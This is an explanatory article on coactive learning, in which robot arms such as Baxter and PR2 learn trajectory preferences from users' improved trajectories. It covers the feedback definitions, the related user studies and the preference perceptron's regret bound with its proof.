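# Coactive learning: teaching robot arms from improved trajectories

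## Why good robot trajectories are hard to specify or demonstrate

Coactive learning is a machine learning method in which a system proposes an output, a person responds with a somewhat better one, and the system adjusts its later proposals based on the difference. Pannaga Shivaswamy and Thorsten Joachims, computer scientists at Cornell University, developed it in 2011 and 2012 with search engines in mind. From 2013, Ashesh Jain, Ashutosh Saxena and other Cornell researchers used it to teach robot arms to move groceries and household goods around people and fragile things.

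One test setting was a supermarket checkout, where Baxter, a two-armed assembly-line robot, had to carry a kitchen knife along the counter while a person stood close by. Many motions would get the knife across without hitting anything, but in some of them the blade sweeps past the person's arm. Anyone at the counter would want the robot to keep the knife close to itself and well away from people, but a planner that only avoids collisions doesn't favour such a motion. Saxena admitted in Popular Science's *Robot Pretends To Almost (Not Really) Eviscerate Human With Knife, For Science* that the knife video was a bit of a gag, and bare blades are rare in shops. His everyday example was a pen. People find it obvious that they shouldn't hold one too close to somebody, but a robot has to be given that sense.

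### The arm and its planner

Baxter and the PR2, the robot used in the household experiments, have seven joints in each arm. Each joint adds one degree of freedom, or independent way to move, so a list of seven angles specifies the arm's whole posture, called its configuration. Specifying the hand's position and orientation takes only six numbers, three for each. The extra degree of freedom usually lets the arm hold the same object in the same place with the elbow high, low or out to the side, and people do not like all of these equally. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) shows two ways of moving a flower vase past other items, one that contorts the arm and one that tilts the vase.

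A trajectory is the full motion from start to goal, and roboticists describe it as a sequence of waypoints, each a single arm configuration. For a seven-joint arm, fifty waypoints make a list of 350 angles. Ten settings per joint already give ten million possible configurations for a single waypoint, so the space of trajectories is too large to search exhaustively, and planners for these arms sample it instead.

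The Cornell group used the rapidly-exploring random tree, which LaValle introduced in *Rapidly-Exploring Random Trees* in 1998. The tree starts as a single point, the arm's current configuration. The program picks a random configuration, finds the nearest point on the tree, and takes a small step from that point towards the random one. If the step avoids obstacles, its end becomes a new point on the tree. The program repeats this until a branch reaches the goal, and that branch is the trajectory. Points on the tree's outer edge border the most unexplored space, so they are the most likely to be nearest to a random configuration, and the tree grows mainly into regions it has not yet reached. A naive random walk, by contrast, keeps revisiting the area around its start.

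Two runs of this program generally give different trajectories because the draws are random, so repeated runs provide a set of candidates to choose from. The loop only tests whether a configuration is allowed, which for an arm mostly means free of collisions. The program would therefore generate the same candidates for a knife as for a ruler of the same shape, and choosing among them requires another criterion.

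### Preferences as a score

Which candidate trajectory is better depends on the context x, the information the system has before it acts, such as the task, the objects and the surroundings. Jain and colleagues want a glass of water to travel upright, without jerks and at a safe distance from electronic devices. Eggs should stay low over the counter because they break, according to the Cornell press release *Knife-wielding robot trains for grocery checkout job using new coactive learning technique* (2013), and sharp objects should not travel in a wide swing. A path that suits the eggs could be wrong for the water if it passes over a laptop.

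Coactive learning assumes that every trajectory y in every context x has a definite utility to the user, U(x,y), written s*(x,y) in the robot papers. The learner never observes this utility, and the user may well be unable to state it, but the user can recognise that one trajectory is better than another.

In place of the utility, the learner keeps an estimate of its own, the score. The program first turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, its features, written φ(x,y). The smallest gap between the carried object and a person could be one such number. Each feature has a weight, and a linear score is the weighted sum:

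w·φ(x,y) = w₁φ₁(x,y) + w₂φ₂(x,y) + …

Suppose there are two features, the gap between blade and person and the length of the path, both in metres. Trajectory A passes 0.2 m from the person and is 1.0 m long; trajectory B passes at 0.6 m and is 1.4 m long. With weights 0 and −1, only path length affects the score, so A scores −1.0, B scores −1.4, and the robot proposes A. With weights 3 and −1, A scores −0.4, B scores 0.4, and the robot proposes B. Only the weights differ between the two cases, while the planner and features stay the same, and learning means finding good weights.

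Neither number in the example depends on what the hand is holding, so a robot with these features would keep the same wide distance when carrying a box of cereal as when carrying a knife. Jain and colleagues address this by building features from object properties such as "sharp", "heavy" and "fragile", but a linear score still cannot express a distinction that its features leave out.

Coactive learning is a form of online learning, so the system learns its weights over a series of rounds. In each round, it receives a context, proposes something, gets a response, and updates the weights before the next context arrives. Much of machine learning instead fits weights to a fixed dataset collected beforehand, usually assuming that every example came independently from the same source. In online learning, the contexts can come in any order and from anywhere, which suits a robot that works in one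 kitchen this week and another the next. Bad early proposals also count against the learner, because a person has to put up with them.

### Writing the preferences down

The oldest remedy is to have engineers code the preferences into the planner. Many planners minimise a cost function that engineers can supply, and researchers in human-robot interaction had already written constraints on how far a robot stays from a person, whether the person can see it, and how comfortably the person can reach. A rule such as "keep blades half a metre from people" would be easy to add.

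Jain and colleagues object that such preferences are hard to describe or even anticipate before anyone knows where the robot will work. Their example is that heavy items should not pass over fragile ones. This rule concerns pairs of objects and makes the straight path wrong. It also leaves open how wide the detour should be and what should give way when the detour takes a sack of potatoes close to the cashier. Someone would have to think of both the rule and its exceptions.

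To compare with their own method, the researchers wrote a planner with hand-coded preferences, such as keeping a flower vase upright. It ranked trajectories fairly well for fragile goods, but for sharp objects near people it did hardly better than a planner with no preferences. This is weak evidence against hand-coding in general, since it tests only one set of rules, written by a team with a rival method. The argument from anticipation is stronger and doesn't depend on how good those rules were.

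### Showing the robot the motion

The other established remedy is learning from demonstration, in which a person performs the task and the robot learns to reproduce it. By 2013, researchers had used it to teach a model helicopter aerobatics and a robot arm the ball-in-a-cup game. For an arm, the most direct form is kinesthetic teaching, in which the teacher guides the arm through the motion by hand while its motors cancel its weight.

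The arm's spare degree of freedom also makes demonstration harder for the teacher. Jain and colleagues point out that the teacher has to supply both the hand's position and the whole arm's configuration at every moment, consistently in space and time. Many methods that learn from demonstrations then treat the result as the best possible motion. Later methods tolerate noise but still assume that the demonstration is close to the best, or at least better than small variations on it.

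In *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012) asked 34 students with no background in robotics to guide the seven-jointed arm of a humanoid robot through small tasks, such as putting a block through a hole without touching other blocks. When the robot recorded the whole motion, 16 of the 34 taught the task with full success, nine had partial success and nine failed. Many practised until they could do it in one take. The students also taught gestures, such as a salute, and two animation experts rated these lower when the robot had recorded the whole motion than when it had stored only a few chosen configurations. The researchers attributed this partly to how hard it is to move such an arm smoothly.

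Another condition in the study was close to coactive learning. Twenty-two of the students received a motion that slightly failed, for example with a fingertip missing its target by a few centimetres, and corrected it one configuration at a time. Fourteen (64%) succeeded fully, compared with 46% when recording a whole motion, and two failed. The correction condition always came last, so some of the gain may be due to practice. Twelve of the 22 students said that starting from the flawed motion made teaching easier than starting from their own, five said it was harder, and five saw no difference.

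Kinesthetic teaching looks better in more recent studies than in the Cornell papers, which describe it as "extremely challenging". In *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025), 12 students tried it alongside two kinds of remote control, a virtual-reality handset and a desktop controller. Guiding the arm by hand took the least practice. One demonstrator had earlier recorded 100 motions per method for each of three tasks. Robots trained on the hand-guided data were the most successful on two tasks but did worse on the third, which required the arm to press hard. The students still preferred remote control for collecting data in bulk, because guiding an arm is physical work and the robot must replay every motion afterwards. Remote control is now the main way to gather such data.

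Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, a study with eight participants, all of whom named hand guidance as the easiest method. When the robot replayed their hand-guided motions, it succeeded 88% of the time at moving a peg into a bowl, but only 58% of the time at wrapping a cable around a fixture. Joystick and hand-gesture control did even worse on the cable. They also note that hand guidance requires the user to think about the whole arm, not just its hand.

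So people can guide a seven-jointed arm through a short task, and mostly find it natural. The case against demonstration has to rest on a narrower claim, that demonstrating the motion one would *most* want is harder than demonstrating one that works. These success rates do not measure that difficulty. A replay counts as a success when the peg lands in the bowl, however the arm got there, so a motion can pass that test while swinging a blade past someone's face. The experts' scores for the gestures come closer to measuring the difficulty, and they fit what Jain and colleagues would expect, though the study was small.

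### Improving the robot's own proposal

Coactive learning does not require the user to provide the best motion. The robot samples some trajectories, ranks them by its current score and shows the top one. The user accepts it or returns something better, by picking another trajectory from the list or by moving a single waypoint. The robot then shifts its weights towards the features of the improved trajectory and away from those of its own. The idea came from web search. In an example from *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012), a search engine shows pages in the order A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D. The user would evidently have preferred B, D, A, C. That ranking is better than the one shown, though probably not the best possible, since there may be better pages further down that the user never looked at. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015)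 point out in *Coactive Learning* that the user cannot search all the alternatives and the system does not know the utility, so each supplies something the other lacks. They prove that the average loss of utility shrinks towards zero over the rounds, provided that each correction closes at least a fixed fraction of the gap to the best output.

The 2012 paper tests whether clicks carry this information, using records of 16 students who answered ten questions with Google. The ranking inferred from the clicks was better than the displayed one for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the clicks implied no change. No comparable stream of clicks exists for a robot arm, so someone has to give the corrections deliberately.

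The model first appeared, without its present name, in a short November 2011 preprint by Shivaswamy and Joachims, *Online Learning with Preference Feedback*, which already contained the algorithm and a proof. The 2012 conference paper named it and conjectured that personal robotics would fit the same scheme. In one 2013 paper, Jain and colleagues, including Joachims, trained Baxter on 16 checkout tasks. In another, *Beyond Geometric Path Planning*, Jain, Sharma and Saxena added the PR2 and 35 household tasks. The general theory was published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in May 2015, and the robot work in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* the same year. The open version of the robot article, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016), defines an expert as someone who can demonstrate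 the optimal trajectory. It assumes users who never demonstrate that trajectory and can only provide one better than the robot's.

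## An improved output as feedback

A person who corrects a robot can make its trajectory much better, a little better or, by mistake, worse. How fast a coactive learner improves depends on how often each of these happens, so Shivaswamy and Joachims define the quality of a correction before proving anything about learning from it. They define it in terms of the user's hidden utilities, which are needed only for the mathematical analysis.

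### One round of coactive learning

Number the rounds t = 1, 2, …, T. In round t the learner receives a context xₜ and proposes the output yₜ that has the highest score under its current weights. The user answers with an output ȳₜ, which should be better than the proposal whenever something better exists:

U(xₜ,ȳₜ) > U(xₜ,yₜ)

If nothing better exists, the user returns the proposal unchanged. Either way, the learner has only the pair of outputs to learn from.

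Write yₜ* for the best output in context xₜ. The regret after T rounds is the average utility lost by proposing yₜ instead:

REG_T = (1/T) Σₜ [U(xₜ,yₜ*) − U(xₜ,yₜ)]

The improved output ȳₜ does not appear in this formula, so only better proposals can reduce the regret. A user who repairs a bad trajectory by hand may end up with a good motion in that round, but the bad proposal still counts in full toward the regret.

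### How much better the output must be

*Better* alone is a weak requirement. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016), a paper on eliciting preferences over configurable items, describes the assumption as a user who can always improve on a proposal that isn't optimal, mistakes aside. But someone who improved every trajectory by a hair would fit that description and teach the robot almost nothing. Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore require the improvement to cover at least a fixed fraction α of the gap between the proposed output and the best one:

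U(xₜ,ȳₜ) − U(xₜ,yₜ) ≥ α [U(xₜ,yₜ*) − U(xₜ,yₜ)]

Here α is greater than 0 and at most 1. They call feedback that meets this condition in every round strictly α-informative.

Suppose the robot proposes a trajectory with utility 0.55, the user returns one with utility 0.85, and the best possible trajectory has utility 1.05. The proposal is 0.50 below the best, and the user has closed 0.30 of that gap, so α = 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. If a later proposal has utility 0.95, the gap is only 0.10, and an improvement of 0.06 gives the same α. The improvement needed for a given α shrinks as the robot's proposals get better, which is reasonable because good trajectories are harder to improve by a large amount.

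The condition sets a minimum, so feedback that satisfies it for one value of α also satisfies it for every smaller value, as Shivaswamy and Joachims pointed out in 2011. They simulated users on Yahoo! search data, some meeting the condition for α = 1 and others for α = 0.1. Regret was higher with α = 0.1, but by much less than a factor of ten, because those simulated users often gave better feedback than the condition required.

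Real users will sometimes miss the minimum. To allow for this, the definition includes a slack ξₜ, the amount by which a round's feedback falls short:

U(xₜ,ȳₜ) − U(xₜ,yₜ) ≥ α [U(xₜ,yₜ*) − U(xₜ,yₜ)] − ξₜ

With α = 0.6 and the original gap of 0.50, the required improvement is 0.30. A returned trajectory with utility 0.65 improves on the proposal by only 0.10, so the slack is 0.20. One with utility 0.45 is worse than the proposal and has a slack of 0.40. In the 2012 paper, slack is never negative. The 2015 article by Shivaswamy and Joachims replaces the inequality with an equation and lets slack go below zero, so returning the best trajectory gives a slack of −0.20. Since their basic regret bound depends on the average slack, an unusually good correction in one round can make up for a poor one in another.

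A third version asks only for improvement on average over the different things a user might return:

E[U(xₜ,ȳₜ) − U(xₜ,yₜ)] ≥ α [U(xₜ,yₜ*) − U(xₜ,yₜ)] − ξ̄ₜ

This is expected α-informative feedback, where ξ̄ₜ is the slack that remains after averaging. For example, a user shown a trajectory with utility 0.55 might return one with utility 0.95 four times out of five and one with utility 0.45 otherwise. The average utility is 0.85, so the feedback is again 0.6-informative without any slack, even though one correction in five makes the trajectory worse. The guarantee is also weaker, because it bounds only the expected regret.

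### What other methods learn from

Several established learning problems differ from coactive learning mainly in the feedback the learner receives. The table shows each kind of feedback for the robot's proposal with utility 0.55.

| Feedback | What the learner receives |
|---|---|
| Optimal label | The best trajectory, without its utility |
| Numerical rating (bandits) | The number 0.55 |
| Full information (expert advice) | The utility of every possible trajectory |
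| Comparison (dueling bandits) | Which is better of two trajectories that the algorithm chose |
| Improved output (coactive learning) | A better trajectory that the user chose |

An optimal label is coactive feedback with α = 1 and no slack. Jain and colleagues therefore describe maximum margin planning, an older method that learns from an expert's trajectories, as a special case of their algorithm. Optimal labels are hard to get for the same reasons that the best motion is hard to demonstrate.

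A user can rate a trajectory without finding a better one. In a bandit problem, the algorithm picks an option and observes a reward only for that option. Shivaswamy and Joachims doubt that users can assign such numbers consistently. Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, in *A Survey of Preference-based Online Learning with Bandit Algorithms*, likewise note that many applications offer no numerical rewards, only judgments that one option is better than another. A rating also doesn't indicate which trajectory would be better. Learning with expert advice avoids that problem because the learner finds out how every option would have done. An investor can get this information by looking up all the closing prices, but a user can't rate every motion of a seven-jointed arm.

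Coactive learning is most closely related to dueling bandits. In both, the learner finds out only which of two options is better, but a dueling bandit algorithm has to choose both options itself. If few of the possible trajectories keep the knife well away from the cashier, an algorithm that picks pairs blindly will mostly compare one bad motion with another. A user who moves the arm aside gives the algorithm a good motion immediately, so it has less exploring to do. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, consider this the main theoretical advantage of coactive learning. They point out that for linear scores, the coactive regret bound does not depend on the number of options or weights, whereas it is easy to construct problems where dueling bandits need excessive exploration.

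However, users explore more with some kinds of feedback than with others. When Jain and colleagues let users pick a better trajectory from the robot's ranked list, users could choose only among candidates the planner had generated. If all of them were bad, the user had nothing good to return. Picking from a list is much closer to a dueling comparison than moving the arm by hand is.

### Is improving easier than demonstrating?

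The case for using improved outputs as feedback assumes that people can recognise a better output, that they can produce or find one, and that doing so takes less effort than working out and demonstrating the best one. If these assumptions hold, a robot can learn from people who could not supply the best output.

Shivaswamy and Joachims support the argument with a model of a boundedly rational user, who cannot search every output and so picks roughly the best from a smaller set the user has gathered, perhaps by browsing or rephrasing a query. If the set includes the proposal and the user judges correctly, the result can't be worse than the proposal. A larger or better-chosen set gives a higher α. Jain and colleagues make the same point by analogy with web search, where naming the best pages for a query is much harder than clicking on the better ones among those displayed.

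The evidence that people can recognise and find improvements comes from the clicks of 16 students using Google. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, had collected this data to study search behaviour. Five of the ten questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and five for a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. An eye-tracker recorded where the students looked, and only these 16 had usable recordings. Some students saw Google's results in the normal order, others saw the top two swapped or the first page reversed, and none suspected any tampering.

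On average, a student needed 2.2 queries and 1.8 clicks per question. Shivaswamy and Joachims took the ranking from the first query and moved every result the student had clicked, in any of the queries, to the top. They compared the new ranking with the original using relevance judgments from five other students and a standard measure that adds up the relevance of the top ten results, giving less weight to lower positions. About 60% of the new rankings were better and 10% were worse. Most of the ties arose because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. Among the rankings that changed, about 80% improved.

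The manipulated pages tested whether the feedback stays accurate when the ranking is bad. If people could improve only good rankings, the feedback would fail early in training, when a learner's proposals are poor. The feedback stayed accurate in all three conditions. Shivaswamy and Joachims suggest that two effects work against each other, because good results are harder to find in a bad ranking but a bad ranking is easier to beat.

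The original study gives less reason to trust users' judgment. With the top two results swapped, the judges considered the second result more relevant in 36 cases. Students clicked only the first in ten of these and only the second in seven. When the first result was more relevant, they clicked only the first result in 15 cases and only the second in one. Joachims and colleagues attribute this preference for the first result to trust in the search engine. They also found that students settled for less relevant results when the results were worse overall. Because of both effects, a click is an unreliable sign that a page is good in absolute terms, but a much more reliable sign that it is better than a result the student skipped. In the study's first phase, with unaltered rankings, such comparisons agreed with a judge's preference 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 90%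 of the time.

Comparisons became less reliable when the skipped result came from an earlier query and was no longer on the screen. With reversed rankings, they were no more accurate than chance. Joachims and colleagues suspect the students' memory was the problem. This could matter for robots, because a person who watches candidate trajectories one after another also has to compare them from memory.

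These results support the premises that people recognise and find improvements, at least in web search, where a better result may be two lines further down. They don't give a value for α, which would require knowing the best possible ranking. They also don't test the premise about effort. The students simply clicked on results while looking for answers, and the researchers' rule turned those clicks into rankings. Nobody asked the students to write out an ideal ranking for comparison.

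For robot arms, the premise about effort has less support than one might expect. The students in Akgun and colleagues' study leaned towards correcting a flawed motion rather than starting afresh, but they were only trying to make the motion work. Jain and colleagues' users gave about five corrections per task, so the effort of all five should be compared with that of one demonstration, but no group in their study gave demonstrations. Some of the newest work on edited text also lacks evidence from people. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), a theoretical analysis of how language models can learn from users' edits, leaves a human study to future work.

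### Corrections that strain the definition

Utility is a single number, so a correction that helps in one respect and harms in another counts by its net effect. Suppose the user pulls the knife away from a person, which raises utility by 0.30, but this brings the arm closer to a laptop, which lowers utility by 0.10. If the gap between the proposed trajectory and the best one is 0.50, the net gain of 0.20 closes 40% of it, which is good feedback. However, the learner can't tell which change the user intended, so it shifts its weights towards both and may need a later correction to learn to avoid laptops again. If moving closer to the laptop had lowered utility by 0.40, the corrected trajectory would have been worse than the proposal.

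A reviewer of the 2013 robot paper for NIPS, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews, wrote that there must be many situations in which users return an inferior trajectory because they haven't considered all its aspects and its relation to nearby objects. Jain and colleagues replied that the feedback has to be α-informative only in expectation.

That answers part of the objection, because if the user overlooks the laptop only now and then, good corrections can outweigh the bad ones on average. But the expectation is taken over the corrections a user might return for the *same* proposal in the *same* context. Someone who never thinks about laptops will make the same mistake every time, so the average correction will be bad too. Jain and colleagues' later article counts such bias as slack, which keeps the mathematics correct, but the robot still learns the wrong lesson.

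Overcorrection is harder to classify. Suppose the user wants the arm to pass 0.5 m from a person and loses utility in proportion to the error. The robot proposes 0.1 m, and the user pushes the arm out to 0.8 m. The error falls from 0.4 m to 0.3 m, so the correction closes a quarter of the gap and counts as an improvement. A correction beyond 0.9 m would be worse than the robot's proposal.

A correction can also be an improvement and still upset the learner. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, describe a person who pushes a robot arm too far from a pitcher. The robot then swings between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it, the person keeps correcting, and the estimate never settles. The learning rule they analyse compares the state after the person's push with the state the robot would have reached alone. With a linear score, it changes the weights in proportion to the difference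 in features, much as the coactive algorithm does. If e is the remaining error in the weights, g the direction of the update and η its step size, the error shrinks only when

η²‖g‖² < 2η (e·g)

For a single weight, this means the update must go in the right direction and be less than twice the error. If the true weight is 1.0 and the estimate is 0.4, an update of 0.9 overshoots to 1.3 but still brings the estimate closer. An update of 1.5 takes it to 1.9, which is further off than before.

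Mehta and colleagues want the weights to converge within a single interaction. The coactive guarantee covers the average utility lost over many rounds and does not ensure that the weights ever converge. Their example therefore doesn't refute the guarantee, but it does show that a person could spend a whole session pushing the arm back and forth even when every assumption about improvement holds.

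Users who accept a "good enough" trajectory are a more serious problem, and probably a common one. Suppose the robot proposes a trajectory with utility 0.85, the best has utility 1.05, and the user accepts the proposal. The returned output is the proposal itself, so the improvement is zero and the slack is α times the gap, here 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12. The weights don't change either, because the two outputs have identical features. Given the same choice again, the robot will propose the same trajectory and lose the same 0.20, and the theory doesn't guarantee that this loss will ever shrink.

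A satisfied user has lost nothing only if they are indifferent between the two trajectories, in which case both should have the same utility. If the user would have preferred the other trajectory but didn't think another correction was worth the trouble, there is a real gap in utility. The learner cannot distinguish these cases, because the user accepts the trajectory in both.

Jain and colleagues told the participants in their user study to give feedback until they were satisfied with the top-ranked trajectory. Afterwards the participants rated the results from 1 to 5. The five who trained Baxter gave their own trajectories average ratings between 3.0 and 4.4. The user whose average was 3.0 gave the other users' trajectories an average of 3.7, so this user had apparently stopped before reaching motions they would have preferred. Each user had only ten tasks and the ratings varied by about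 a point, so the difference may be chance. Still, an average of 3.0 is hardly evidence that people stop only at the best trajectory.

All of these cases fit the definition if the slack is large enough. Shivaswamy and Joachims acknowledge that the same is true of feedback of any quality, including feedback that always makes things worse. Once slack is included, the assumption that feedback is α-informative can't be false unless it also requires the slack to be small for some reasonably large α.

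Choosing a smaller α does not always help. The regret bound includes each round's slack divided by α, which, when the definition holds as an equation, works out as

ξₜ/α = gap − improvement/α

When the correction is a small improvement, lowering α reduces this term but weakens the bound elsewhere. If the user accepts the proposal, the improvement is zero and the term equals the gap for any α. If the correction is harmful, lowering α increases the term. With a gap of 0.50 and a correction that makes the trajectory worse by 0.10, the term is 0.60 at α = 1 and 1.00 at α = 0.2.

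Researchers can calculate slack in a simulation, where they set the utilities themselves. With a real user, they know neither the utilities nor the best output, so they have to judge the slack from how well the learner does. *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) shows that in web search, the early coactive algorithms can be unstable and ineffective when the feedback contains substantial bias and noise. The paper proposes showing users slightly altered rankings, which worked substantially better than the existing methods in tests on benchmarks and with users of a live search engine.

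## The regret guarantee and its proof

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove their guarantee for a very simple algorithm, the preference perceptron. It keeps one weight per feature, starts with every weight at zero, and repeats four steps:

1. The learner receives the context xₜ.
2. It proposes the output yₜ with the highest score under its current weights, wₜ·φ(xₜ,yₜ).
3. The user returns ȳₜ.
4. The learner adds the features of the improved output to its weights and subtracts those of the proposal: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + φ(xₜ,ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ,yₜ).

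The algorithm never uses α or the slack, which are needed only to analyse it. It also has no step size to tune. Because the weights start at zero, doubling every update would only double the weights, and the same output would still score highest.

The name comes from the perceptron, a much older algorithm for classification. Its update looks the same, but the perceptron needs the correct label as feedback, and its standard analysis counts mistakes. Regret depends on how bad each trajectory is, so one that is slightly too long adds less regret than one that sweeps a knife past someone's arm.

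### One correction, worked through

Suppose a planner offers three trajectories for carrying a knife past a person. The robot scores each from 0 to 1 on two features, clearance from the person and shortness. The user's hidden weights are 1 for clearance and 0.5 for shortness, so the trajectories have utilities 0.55, 0.85 and 1.05, as in the earlier examples.

| Trajectory | Clearance | Shortness | Hidden utility | Score after one correction |
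|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | −0.14 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.30 |

With zero weights all three trajectories score 0, and the robot happens to show A. The user returns B. The new weights are B's features minus A's:

(0.5, 0.7) − (0.1, 0.9) = (0.4, −0.2)

Under these weights C has the highest score, so the robot shows C next. C is the best of the three, and better than anything the user has shown the robot. The correction from A to B traded shortness for clearance, and C goes further in the same direction.

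This extrapolation can also go too far. If the planner had generated a fourth trajectory with clearance 1.0 and shortness 0, the robot would have scored it at 0.40 and shown it instead of C. The fourth trajectory's utility is only 1.00, so the user would have had to correct the robot again.

### The bound

For the preference perceptron, Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the regret, the average utility lost per round, satisfies

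REG_T ≤ (1/αT) Σₜ ξₜ + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T)

Here w* is the list of hidden weights, so U(x,y) = w*·φ(x,y). The bars denote the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. R is an upper limit on the length of any output's features.

The first term is the average slack divided by α, and it does not shrink with more rounds. For a user who always accepts a trajectory 0.20 below the best, it stays at 0.20. The second term is the regret due to learning, which falls in proportion to 1/√T. If the feedback is strictly α-informative, all the slack can be set to zero and the regret shrinks towards zero.

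### The proof

The proof tracks the weight vector's length and its component along the hidden weights as corrections accumulate. The update in round t is δₜ = φ(xₜ,ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ,yₜ).

The first step limits the length. Expanding the square gives

‖wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖wₜ‖² + 2wₜ·δₜ + ‖δₜ‖²

The middle term contains wₜ·δₜ, the score of the user's output minus the score of the proposal. The learner proposed the output with the highest score, so this difference is zero or negative. The last term is at most 4R², because δₜ is the difference between two vectors of length at most R. Each round therefore adds at most 4R² to the squared length, and after T rounds

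‖w_{T+1}‖ ≤ 2R√T

This step assumes that the features are bounded and that the learner maximises its score exactly, which a robot that only samples trajectories may not do.

The second step measures the alignment with the hidden weights. Since the weights are the sum of all updates,

w*·w_{T+1} = Σₜ w*·δₜ = Σₜ [U(xₜ,ȳₜ) − U(xₜ,yₜ)]

The alignment equals the total improvement the user has made, even though the learner never observes utility values. The second equality requires utility to be linear in features the learner can compute, with the same w* in every round. If the user's preferences drifted, each round would have its own hidden weights, and the sum would no longer be the alignment with any single vector.

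The third step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is never greater than the product of their lengths. It assumes nothing about users or robots. Combined with the first two steps, it gives

Σₜ [U(xₜ,ȳₜ) − U(xₜ,yₜ)] ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖w_{T+1}‖ ≤ 2R‖w*‖√T

This inequality is the main step in the proof because it means the average improvement must shrink as T grows. If the user improved every proposal by some fixed amount, the left side would grow in proportion to T and eventually exceed the right side, which grows only with √T.

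Small improvements alone wouldn't prove that the proposals are good, so the last step brings in the α-informative condition. Substituting it for each improvement gives

α Σₜ [U(xₜ,yₜ*) − U(xₜ,yₜ)] − Σₜ ξₜ ≤ 2R‖w*‖√T

Moving the slack to the right and dividing by αT gives the bound.

The example satisfies both bounds. After one correction, the weights are (0.4, −0.2), and their squared length is 0.20, well under 4R² = 3.6. Their inner product with (1, 0.5) is 0.30, which is the amount by which B improves on A. The Cauchy–Schwarz upper bound on this inner product is 0.50.

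The proof assumes nothing about how the contexts relate to each other, so the theorem holds even if the robot never sees the same context twice. Shivaswamy and Joachims call it trivial when the robot sees only a few contexts repeatedly. It could then replay the user's last correction in each context and would need no features. With α = 0.6, the gap in one context would shrink from 0.50 to at most 0.20 after one correction and at most 0.08 after two.

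The theorem holds for any choice of w*, with the slack computed for that w*, so it still applies when a user's true utility is not linear. In that case, w* can define the linear utility that fits best, and the misfit is counted as slack. The regret is then also measured by that linear utility, which may differ from what the user really cares about.

### How much the bound promises

In the example, R is 0.95 and ‖w*‖ is 1.12. With α = 0.6 and no slack, the bound is 3.54/√T, or about 0.35 after 100 rounds. The robot can lose at most 0.50 in any round, which happens when it shows A. The bound is higher than that until round 50, so even a robot that never learns satisfies it until then. After five rounds, for example, the bound is 1.58, more than three times the largest possible loss.

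The theorem therefore can't explain why Jain and colleagues' users were satisfied after about five corrections per task. The bound is loose partly because its factor of 2R allows for two feature vectors pointing in opposite directions. The two that differ most here, A and C, are exactly 1.0 apart. Using 1.0 in place of 2R brings the bound below 0.50 from round 14, but it is still 0.83 after five rounds.

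The robot in the example does far better than the bound. If the same three trajectories came up 100 times, it would lose 0.50 once and nothing afterwards, an average of 0.005 per round. The bound is about 70 times higher because it must hold for every possible sequence of contexts. Quick learning on a real robot has to come from the specifics of the problem, such as features that suit the task or similar contexts.

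The loss in any particular round can also be far from the average. After 10,000 rounds the bound on the average is 0.035, which still permits a total loss of about 354, enough for the robot to show the worst trajectory around 700 times. The theorem allows some of those to come late, after a long run of good motions.

### No algorithm does better in general

Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that the 1/√T rate can't be improved without further assumptions. They construct a problem in which every round concerns a feature that didn't matter in any earlier round.

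There are T rounds and T features. In round t the learner chooses +1 or −1, which becomes the value of feature t, and all other features are zero. The user always returns the opposite value. Hidden weight t has magnitude 1/√T and the opposite sign to the learner's choice, so the user's choice is always better. The weight vector has length 1.

The user's answer is always the best output, so α = 1 and there is no slack. The learner still loses 2/√T in every round, because the right choice has utility 1/√T and the wrong one has −1/√T. Earlier corrections don't help, because each concerns a feature that never comes up again. With R = 1, ‖w*‖ = 1 and α = 1, the upper bound is also 2/√T, so it is exact on this problem.

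The construction needs a new feature for every round. A robot with 100 features would run out of new ones after 100 rounds, and from then on its earlier corrections would give it some information about later rounds. The lower bound leaves open whether a learner with a fixed list of features can do better in the long run.

### Variants of the algorithm

A busy system may not be able to update after every round. If it updates once every k rounds, it adds up k corrections to proposals that all maximised the same score. The middle term in the first step of the proof is still zero or negative, but the combined update can have length 2Rk. After T/k updates, the squared length of the weight vector can reach 4R²kT, so the second term of the bound grows by a factor of √k. It then takes k times as many rounds to reach the same bound. In simulations with k up to 50, Shivaswamy and Joachims found a much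 smaller slowdown.

If the feedback is α-informative only on average, the same proof, with expected values throughout, gives the same bound on the expected regret. In a test of this, randomly chosen outputs were mixed into the simulated users' answers while the feedback stayed 0.5-informative on average. The regret still approached zero, and after many rounds it was hardly different from the regret with consistent feedback.

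Another variant updates the weights by multiplication and keeps their sum at one. Its bound grows with the logarithm of the number of features, which helps when only a few features matter.

Ordinary regret is the same for one loss of 0.50 as for ten losses of 0.05. For a robot with a knife, one close pass might be much worse than ten slightly long detours. A convex loss, such as the square of the lost utility, can give large losses this extra weight. Shivaswamy and Joachims handle such losses by shrinking the updates in proportion to 1/√t and keeping the weights within a bounded set. The excess loss again falls as 1/√T. However, this bound includes only positive slack, so an unusually good correction no longer makes up for a bad one.

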